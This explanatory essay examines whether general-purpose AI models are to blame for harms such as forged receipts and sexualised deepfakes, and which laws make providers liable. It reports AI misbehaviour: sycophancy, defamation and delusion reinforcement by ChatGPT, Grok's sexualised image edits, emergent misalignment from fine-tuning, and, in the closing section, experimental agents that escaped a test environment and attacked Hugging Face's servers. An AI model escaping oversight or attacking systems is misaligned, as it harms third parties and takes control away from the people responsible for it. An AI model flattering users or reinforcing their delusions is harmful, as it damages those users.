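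Products built on the same model may share its flaws, a risk that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call algorithmic monoculture in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They compare it to Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that put many computers at risk because so many used Intel or ARM-based processors. They present simultaneous failures across AI products as a conjecture. Testers could check it by giving the same difficult requests to products built on one model and to products built on several. Sharing a model also means that one repair can reach many users. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o's sycophantic update for all ChatGPT users, which would have been much harder with thousands of separately trained chatbots.

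The filtering experiments provide the best evidence that models acquire abilities together. Moonshot's cuts to its security data reversed only a sixth of its model's improvement in hacking. But O'Brien and colleagues removed precise biological knowledge with no visible loss in other abilities, so the claim doesn't hold for every ability.

If cheap access matters, some harm should come from people who would not otherwise have caused it. *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* (Singal, 2026) reports research by Socure, an identity-verification company, that suggests this. But such companies have an interest in finding more fraud, and someone new to their records may have committed fraud elsewhere before.

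### The camera and the pen

One argument against blaming a model's generality is that hardly anyone blames pen manufacturers for forgery or camera manufacturers for blackmail. The forger chooses the victim and decides how to use the forged signature. Almost everyone else who owns a pen uses it honestly, so restricting pens would burden millions of people to hinder a few, who could find another tool. By this argument, generality even counts in a model's favour, because a tool suited to everything doesn't encourage any particular abuse.

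However, a pen doesn't give its user the skill to draw a convincing receipt, whereas an image generator supplies the typeface, the layout and the texture of the paper. OpenAI also receives each request and makes the picture on its own servers, while a pen's maker never sees what customers write. That makes OpenAI more like a print shop asked to print someone else's letterhead, which can ask questions or refuse. This comparison doesn't fit developers of open-weight models, who never see the requests.

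Some harmful suggestions come from the system itself. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely said he had committed a double murder. Jacob Irwin's complaint alleges that he told ChatGPT only that talking to his mother had grounded him, and that it responded by suggesting she couldn't understand his work on faster-than-light travel. Neither man was misusing the product, so malicious users can't be blamed for these cases.

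These replies show that a provider can share responsibility with a user, but they don't show that generality is the cause, since a program built only to forge receipts would also do the skilled work. Many of the Americans surveyed by Li and colleagues also wanted shared responsibility, calling on users and the public as well as companies and government to address the risks.

### Tools built for abuse

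Another objection is that much of the harm comes from specialised tools. Nudify services existed before Grok could edit photographs, and Kapoor and colleagues cite a Telegram bot that had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. Their makers have no reason to add refusals, because they sell these tools for abuse. Restricting general models would leave the specialised tools available and might send them more customers.

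But a specialised tool may get its abilities from a general model. Kapoor and colleagues describe how people fine-tune open image models to make sexual pictures of specific individuals, producing models that others can use without technical skill. General tools can also replace specialised ones. Gaetano (2026) reports in *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* that AI has become the most common way to fake receipts for expense fraud, for which people used to rely on templates from dubious websites.

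### Safety and context

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. One of their examples is a phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening something harmful. Its text may contain only a reminder of a close deadline and a request to open an attachment. The danger is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so the model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Email scanners can check the attachment, and Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to work at that later stage.

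The Grok case partly supports them, because Grok's replies showed altered pictures to the victims' followers, and that was a feature of the product on X, not of the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, including AI-made images of child abuse, which are harmful in any context. They originally listed non-consensual intimate imagery too, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether someone has consented. They still think that refusing to generate any nudes is worthwhile, because users lose far less than they would if a model refused to write emails.

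Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place where people use it. The emergent misalignment experiments support this, because fine-tuning alone changed how GPT-4o answered the same questions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their argument is weaker for failures other than misuse.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) also strengthens the case against generality. It explains that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. A general-purpose model isn't limited to a particular context, so if safety depends on context, it is harder to make safe than a product built for one use. For example, a company that offered an email tool only to verified businesses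 could require users to provide the link or attachment and scan it first.

### Measuring marginal risk

To blame generality for a harm, it isn't enough to show that a general model can cause it. The model must add to what people could already do. Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment of this marginal risk into six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
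2. Establish how much of the harm already happens without the models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the models add harm which those defences don't stop.
5. Judge how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The framework was designed for comparing open-weight models with closed models or older technology. The most useful baseline for judging whether generality is to blame is a specialised tool for the same job.

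Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left steps incomplete. Their own analysis found considerable marginal risk for altered intimate images but little for automated searches for software flaws. The second finding now looks outdated, because Kimi K3.1 Pro could exploit most of the real flaws in Moonshot's test even after the company's cuts. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a comparison at release doesn't establish how much harm a model could cause later, partly because users can remove its protections by fine-tuning it. It also finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

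The choice of baseline can hide a gradual increase in harm. If each of ten releases increases a harm by 10%, each increase looks minor compared with the previous release, but together they multiply the harm by about 2.6.

The framework also starts from a named threat, so it can't cover harms that nobody has thought of, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. Those are the harms that make generality worrying, so finding a low risk from each known threat wouldn't prove a general model safe.

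### Forged receipts

The threat is that employees use fake receipts to claim money from their employers. *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that 40% of US employees in a survey for the expense-software company Emburse said they had used AI to make a fake receipt. That total seems to include 19% who invented a purchase, 15% who inflated a real one and 6% who recreated a lost receipt, which isn't necessarily fraud.

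People doctored receipts before image generators existed, as the accountancy body ICAEW (2025) points out, but a convincing fake took editing skills or a paid online service. Finance staff could often spot a doctored receipt by its mismatched fonts or the blurring around an altered figure. A generated receipt has no altered part, and small claims may get automatic approval.

The best data on added harm come from AppZen, a company whose software checks expense claims. AI-generated receipts made up none of the fakes it detected in March 2025, about 14% that September, and 70.8% by mid-May 2026. The last figure is based on 1,471 AI-generated receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies. The receipts totaled $148,143, or about $100 each, compared with $182 for fakes made from templates.

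These shares don't show how much fraud AI has added. If 1,471 receipts were 70.8% of the fakes, AppZen detected about 2,080 in total, about 610 of them made without AI. If AppZen had previously been finding 610 fakes over a similar period, AI more than tripled the number. If it had already been finding 2,080, AI replaced the templates without increasing the number of fakes, and losses would have fallen because the new fakes are for smaller amounts.

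An expense-software executive argues in Accounting Today's *How to tackle the rise of AI-generated receipts* that AI changes how fraud happens without increasing it. The executive's company now flags 18 times as many suspected AI receipts as it did with earlier checks, so better detection may explain part of any apparent rise. AppZen's chief technology officer says fakes are still an "extremely small percentage" of all receipts, according to Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*.

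Some increase is still likely, because making a fake now costs nothing and takes less than a minute. Generality also makes a chatbot harder to block than a website that sells receipt templates, because companies want their staff to use the chatbot for other work. In the Emburse survey, 40% of those who had faked a receipt had used AI that their employer paid for.

The most promising new defence is software that compares each claim with the company's card records, whatever the receipt looks like. This can confirm that the purchase happened, although it doesn't work for cash. Software could also look for the invisible watermarks that Google and OpenAI put in their pictures, which would catch careless employees. In a comment under Schneier on Security's *Faking Receipts with AI* (2025), a reader recommends digitally sealed documents, but a seal shows only that nobody has changed a document since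 it was sealed, not that the document was true.

Employers have to pay for these checks, and honest employees may wait longer for their money. Just over half of the US employees surveyed had already paid overdraft fees, late charges or card interest while waiting for reimbursement. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour defences outside the model, concede that such defences place a great burden on the rest of society.

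The marginal risk from fake receipts therefore looks real but financially modest, and companies have a workable defence. The main uncertainty is how many fakes AppZen misses. Companies could estimate that number by matching a random sample of receipts, including ones that look genuine, to card records every year.

### Forged identity documents

Identity checks are usually stricter than expense checks, and general-purpose AI seems to have added less to identity fraud than to expense fraud. Sumsub (2025), which verifies identities for businesses, found that AI-assisted forgeries rose from none to 2% of fake documents in 2025, and named ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini among the tools used. The overall rate of identity fraud fell from 2.6% to 2.2% over the same period.

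Entrust's *The Professionalization of Fraud* reports a document fraud rate of 2.5% in the year to August 2026, down 44% in two years, which implies a rate of about 4.5% in 2024. Digital forgeries fell from 57.5% of these cases to 28.4%, which implies a drop from about 2.6% of all documents to 0.7%. Most of the fakes, 61.1%, were physical counterfeits, which a chatbot can't print. Fraud at traditional banks fell by 81%, which Entrust attributes to sustained investment in checks, so part of the cost of forgery is spending on defences.

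Other data look worse. According to Digital IT News' *AU10TIX Report Finds AI Identity Fraud Surpassing Forgery*, AI-generated identity fraud overtook physical document forgery in early 2026. AU10TIX analysed more than 9 million transactions, but it studied invented identities that criminals reuse across companies, whereas the Entrust figures cited here cover documents. Biometric Update's *Study finds AI fraud losses decline, but the risks are growing* reports that overall losses from identity fraud were stable but fraudulent new accounts surged, partly because of AI.

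Entrust, Sumsub and AU10TIX all sell identity checks and can count only the fraud they detect. Entrust also found that fakes of medium sophistication rose from about 2% of cases to 39% in a year. If the best fakes now pass its checks, the true fraud rate may have fallen less than the rate it reports.

### Would narrower models be safer?

A product can be narrow even when the model inside it is general. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". However capable its model is, this system can't write a phishing email or draw a receipt. Its errors about hot dogs hardly matter, but the same design could kill someone if it labeled a poisonous mushroom "edible". Narrowing a product removes most of its unexpected harms and leaves errors at one task, which a developer can measure before release.

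Limiting a product to one task doesn't prevent harm when the task itself is harmful, as with a nudify service. Training a model on a narrow task isn't enough either, since fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made its answers worse on unrelated subjects. The restriction has to apply to what the product can output. To measure the benefit of restricting products this way, researchers could randomly assign people either a general chatbot or a set of narrow tools for the same jobs, then compare the harm caused and the work done.

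Narrow models often use less energy, but people would lose a lot if they had only narrow tools. The tenant with the stained ceiling would need one tool to identify the damp, another to write to the landlord and a third to edit the photograph. Companies would build tools for common, profitable tasks, but perhaps not for a tenant who needs the letter in a language with few speakers.

Providers can also keep a general product and restrict the few functions that most endanger other people, such as undressing someone in an uploaded photograph. A woman preparing for breast surgery would then need a clinic's program to see the likely result. That would be a real loss for her, but most users would notice no difference.

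### When the benefits and harms fall on different people

Suppose a million people each get $1 worth of enjoyment from an unrestricted photo editor, while 100 women suffer harm that each would have paid $5,000 to avoid. Subtracting the harm from the enjoyment leaves a net benefit of $500,000. But the women did not choose the risk and may never have used the editor. The users could compensate them and still come out ahead, but this doesn't help the women unless somebody pays them. Many people would also reject the subtraction because they think no amount of amusement can justify taking away a woman's control over sexual images of herself.

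Even if harm can be subtracted from enjoyment, a provider deciding whether to block nudity should count only the enjoyment that the block would remove, not the total. If 1% of users want nudity for harmless reasons, the block removes $10,000 worth of enjoyment and could prevent up to $500,000 of harm. The editor as a whole can therefore be worth having even if its most dangerous function is not.

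A company that loses money to forged receipts often also benefits from the chatbots that can make them. If it buys a chatbot for its staff, it can weigh the time saved against the false claims, and it has a reason to improve its checks. The people in altered photographs have no such choice, and a provider loses little when they are harmed unless it faces legal consequences or public pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of the costs of harmful uses because they profit from the beneficial ones. Bearing those costs would also give a provider a financial reason to drop a function that harms other people more than it benefits users.

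## Who is legally responsible for harms a model was not built for?

No single law makes a provider liable for everything its model does. Different rules depend on the purpose the provider declared, the misuse it could have foreseen, the platform that spread the output, or the safety of the product's design. A provider can therefore be liable under one law but not another for the same image. Users who misuse a model can also be prosecuted, but victims often can't identify them, and punishing one user doesn't change the product.

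### Intended purpose

The AI Act's strictest product rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. The classification depends largely on the system's intended purpose. A program sold for ranking job applicants is high-risk, but a chatbot sold as an everyday assistant is not, even though a manager can paste 50 CVs into it and ask for the best five. EU law on medical devices has the same weakness. Software counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, so a general chatbot usually falls outside those rules even if many people ask it about chest pain.

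The AI Act shifts responsibility to whoever changes a system's purpose. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants can legally become its provider and have to test and document it. The original developer then has to help, for instance by disclosing known limitations and giving technical access. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, exempts a developer from this duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The exemption doesn't require the developer to block such uses. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer with duties it can't fulfil, unless a contract gives it the information it needs.

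The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the same regulation postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Photo editing and conversation are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the rules would do little for a woman whose neighbour has edited a photograph to make her appear naked, or for a teenager who confides in a chatbot.

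### Foreseeable misuse

Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned certain systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Council and the Parliament each added one in March 2026. This was about two months after the surge of Grok pictures. The Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

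A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. It can also break the ban without intending anything of the kind, if two conditions are both met:

- The system's design, training, capabilities or user-facing functions make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct reported misuse.

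Some general image editors accept any photograph and keep the face of the person in it. Their intended purpose is editing pictures, so the provider's liability depends on the two conditions. After last winter, no provider could plausibly call nude edits of real people unforeseeable. The regulation doesn't define "reproducible", but the word presumably excludes a result that nobody can repeat. Grok's sexualised images would count as reproducible in mid-January, when most of Reuters' prompts for them still worked.

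The condition on safeguards is harder to apply. Under the regulation's recitals (the explanatory notes before its articles), safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Examples include data cleaning, refusal training, filters and ways to report abuse. The regulation sets no acceptable failure rate, so it is unclear whether a rate of about 1%, like the one OpenAI reported for Images 2.5, would be low enough for nudity. Regulators may find it more useful to compare a model with its competitors. Other chatbots refused the prompts that Reuters gave Grok, which is good evidence of what the state of the art could prevent.

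The table applies the ban to several kinds of system.

| System | Likely result |
|---|---|
| App advertised for undressing people in photographs | Banned, unless it reliably obtains the consent of the person shown |
| General editor that undresses real people on a plain request | Banned, whatever its provider intended |
| General editor that blocks nearly all such requests and corrects failures | Allowed |
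| Clinic's program that previews breast surgery with the patient's consent | Allowed |
| Editor that puts real people in bikinis | Not covered |

The ban in the last row covers realistic pictures of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. The recitals define intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and exclude partly nude pictures that don't reveal them. Most of the sexualised images that Grok's public account posted on X showed underwear or swimwear, so the ban would have missed many of them. Some pictures of children might also fall outside it. For pictures of children, the regulation uses a 2011 directive's definition of abuse material, which depends on sexual conduct or the depiction of sexual organs. A picture of a girl edited into an ordinary bikini may not meet that definition.

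Open-weight models raise a different problem because users can modify them after downloading them. If a user deletes a separate safety filter from an image generator, the model itself hasn't changed, so the developer could hardly call that a significant technical modification. Fine-tuning the model on thousands of nude pictures probably would be one. For cases in between, under the recitals, which measures count as reasonable can depend on how the developer released the system, and the recitals mention open-source releases. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

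The ban also applies to deployers who use a system to make such material. But the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, so criminal law would normally apply instead to a man who generates fake nudes of a former partner for his own purposes. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing sexual deepfakes without consent where serious harm is likely.

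According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), providers that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company the size of Google, 7% of turnover is the higher limit. The ban does not apply to pictures that Grok made before December 2, so the cases over last winter's images rest on other laws.

### Systemic risk

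The developer of a general-purpose model also has duties that don't depend on any particular product. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities and for firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that its AI Office could enforce these duties only from August 2, 2026. These duties require the developer to disclose information, not to make the model safe, but a downstream firm that knows about a flaw can try to work around it.

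Developers of the most capable models must also test them for systemic risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

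Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks but have more discretion there.

Non-consensual intimate images are not among the four risks. They clearly threaten fundamental rights, which the Commission lists alongside those risks in its summary of the duties. A developer could still argue that the risk is not specific to the most capable models, since small open image generators can also produce such images. The separate ban matters partly because it applies to systems of any size.

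Mental health fits under public health in the Act's definition. The Code uses "harmful manipulation" to mean the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, for instance through campaigns aimed at large populations. That doesn't cover Jacob Irwin's case, in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusion but nobody was running a campaign. A developer that assessed only the four named risks could therefore test for propaganda without testing for cases like his.

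This scheme covers environmental harm most weakly. A developer could treat energy use as a risk to society, but the harm comes from running data centres rather than from the model's capabilities. The Act still requires developers to record a model's known or estimated energy consumption in their technical documentation, which they give to the AI Office on request but don't have to publish.

### Marks, labels and the AI Office

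Other AI Act duties are meant to prevent deception. Since August 2, 2026, chatbots have had to tell users they are dealing with AI, and deployers have had to label deepfakes. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on generated content, though systems on the market before that date had until December 2 to comply. More than 180 organisations had signed a code of practice on marking and labelling by early August. Breaking the marking rule can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Jarovsky.

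These rules would help a voter who sees a fabricated speech, but they would do much less for a woman in a fake nude.

The 2026 regulation also settled who enforces the rules for products like Grok. The AI Office is solely responsible for most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and for those embedded in very large online platforms. Grok on X meets both criteria. National authorities supervise most other systems, such as a shop's chatbot built on another firm's model. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system the Office supervises, the Office has four months to tell the authority whether it will.

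The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding, impose fines, and have a system withdrawn from the market. Members of the public can report suspected violations through an online tool. Enforcement will also depend on staff, and EU lawmakers included a recital urging the Commission to give the office enough permanent experts and money.

### Duties of platforms

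The Digital Services Act regulates platforms rather than models. It requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, which it defines more broadly than the AI Act does. These risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being, so they easily cover sexual deepfakes. These platforms must also assess the risks before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact on them.

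X's launch of public photo editing looks like such a feature, but the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle found that X never assessed Grok in its risk reports. That omission could also matter under the AI Act. The Act's 2026 amendments make these reports the starting point for checking an AI system embedded in a very large platform, so a regulator relying on them could easily overlook a product they leave out.

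Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into the matter on January 12, 2026, and the European Commission opened its own on January 26, according to Ofcom (2026). Ofcom opened its investigation under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it, and remove it swiftly once they know about it. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

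On October 14, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom had found that some age-restricted pornography was open to users who had not proved they were adults (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). X fixed this when Ofcom raised it, and the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom therefore stopped investigating X's duties to protect children from harmful content, without deciding whether X had broken them. The investigation remains open, and Ofcom has made no provisional finding against X. Narrowing the case should speed up the part about the Grok pictures.

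Grok's own app and website are harder to regulate under British law. The Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, doesn't search several websites or databases, and can't make pornography. Even a regulated chatbot may produce pictures that the law doesn't cover. Ofcom concluded in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, and could only consider whether xAI had kept children from accessing pornography on it. A fake nude could therefore trigger a platform's safety duties when Grok posts it under a woman's photograph, but not when a user makes the same image in the app and keeps it.

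Other British laws cover some of this gap. The Information Commissioner's Office is investigating X and xAI over their use of personal data, including whether Grok had suitable safeguards against harmful images. Since February 6, it has been a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. New offences also cover making or supplying tools that generate such images, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on them.

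American federal law deals mainly with publication. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. This should help victims on sites like X, which failed to remove such images promptly when researchers tested it in 2024. But the law doesn't require safeguards in image generators, and it generally doesn't cover pictures of people in bikinis.

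### Defective design and failure to warn

Fines go to governments, so a victim who wants compensation usually has to sue. In the United States, many suits against chatbot companies rely on product liability. A design is typically defective if the maker could have used a safer one at a reasonable cost. In some states, it is also defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Makers generally have to allow for foreseeable misuse, so a chatbot's declared purpose matters less in these suits than under the AI Act.

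The families suing OpenAI can point to possible safer designs. When the company withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, it had an earlier version to go back to. A chatbot could also stop discussing suicide methods with a user who had mentioned hurting himself. But a jury has to weigh the benefits of such designs against the drawbacks for other users, such as a novelist writing about a suicide or a person in distress who needs to keep talking. This comparison is much simpler for a product with a single purpose.

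A plaintiff must also show that the defect contributed to the harm. OpenAI's point about Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts gives the jury another possible cause.

A company can also be liable for failing to warn users of a danger it knew or should have known about. Chatbots usually carry a notice that they can make mistakes. A reader would take that to mean wrong dates or bad arithmetic, and would not learn from it that weeks of conversation might reinforce a delusion. A warning doesn't help the person in an edited photograph, because only the user sees the warning.

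Judges must first decide whether a chatbot is a product, because product liability law traditionally covers goods such as cars, not the ideas in books. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. That line will be hard to draw for a language model, whose design affects users almost entirely through what it writes. Character.AI later settled, so no jury tested the distinction.

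The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts medically recognised damage to mental health as an injury. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it was defective. The directive doesn't compensate people for a loss of privacy alone, so the victim of a fake nude would need to show psychological injury or use another law.

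### Section 230

American platforms have long relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information someone else provided. If a man uploads a fake nude he made at home, the victim can sue him but usually not the site.

The defence is weaker when the company's own model made the content, because the law withholds protection from anyone who helped to develop it, even in part. The user provides a prompt and perhaps a photograph, but the model produces the harmful text or image. The company could argue that its software only carried out the user's instruction, but this is more plausible for a chatbot that corrects a user's spelling than for one that invents a double murder.

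In June, Stan (2026) reported in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. Rejecting the defence lets a case continue, but the plaintiff still has to prove a defect, a deception or some other legal wrong.

### The state suits against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, and it is seeking to hold Sam Altman personally liable. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight coordinated suits in their own courts. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans and compares the suits to earlier consumer protection cases that won $942 million from Meta.

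The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving people about safety. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app, guardrails that users can easily get around, and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. The states present ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of emotion as ways of making users dependent. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

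A deception claim suits a general-purpose product well because the states don't have to examine each of ChatGPT's uses or identify a safer design. They can compare what OpenAI told parents with what it knew, and consumer protection law often lets a state seek penalties without proving that the product caused a particular death. But such a claim penalizes a company for its promises and not necessarily for the danger, so a company could reduce its exposure by promising less and leaving the chatbot as it was. Perhaps for that reason, the states also want courts to order changes to ChatGPT, as Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports. Some of their demands would restrict the development of self-improving models.

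OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards. These measures may reduce harm now, but they don't show whether the company's earlier statements were true when it made them, which the courts have yet to decide.

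### California's public nuisance claim

California sued OpenAI on November 16 over a different kind of unplanned harm. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of the model-hosting site Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

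This case also depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, although it does not involve intimate images or users' mental health. No user had asked for the attack, and OpenAI had not released the models. California argues that the attack was still "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

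The state relies on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean water or safe streets. California courts have applied public nuisance to companies that promoted lead paint. Public nuisance fits this case better than product liability because nobody had bought or used the experimental models. It also lets a court order the company to remove the danger instead of only paying for past damage. But the concept is vague. If any risky technology that affects many people could be a nuisance, companies would struggle to know in advance what the law requires.

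*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards. If no lab knows how to prevent such escapes, that would support OpenAI's argument that it was not unusually careless. But OpenAI could foresee a danger that every lab has identified, and California can ask why it ran the tests with a connection that the agents could use to reach the internet.
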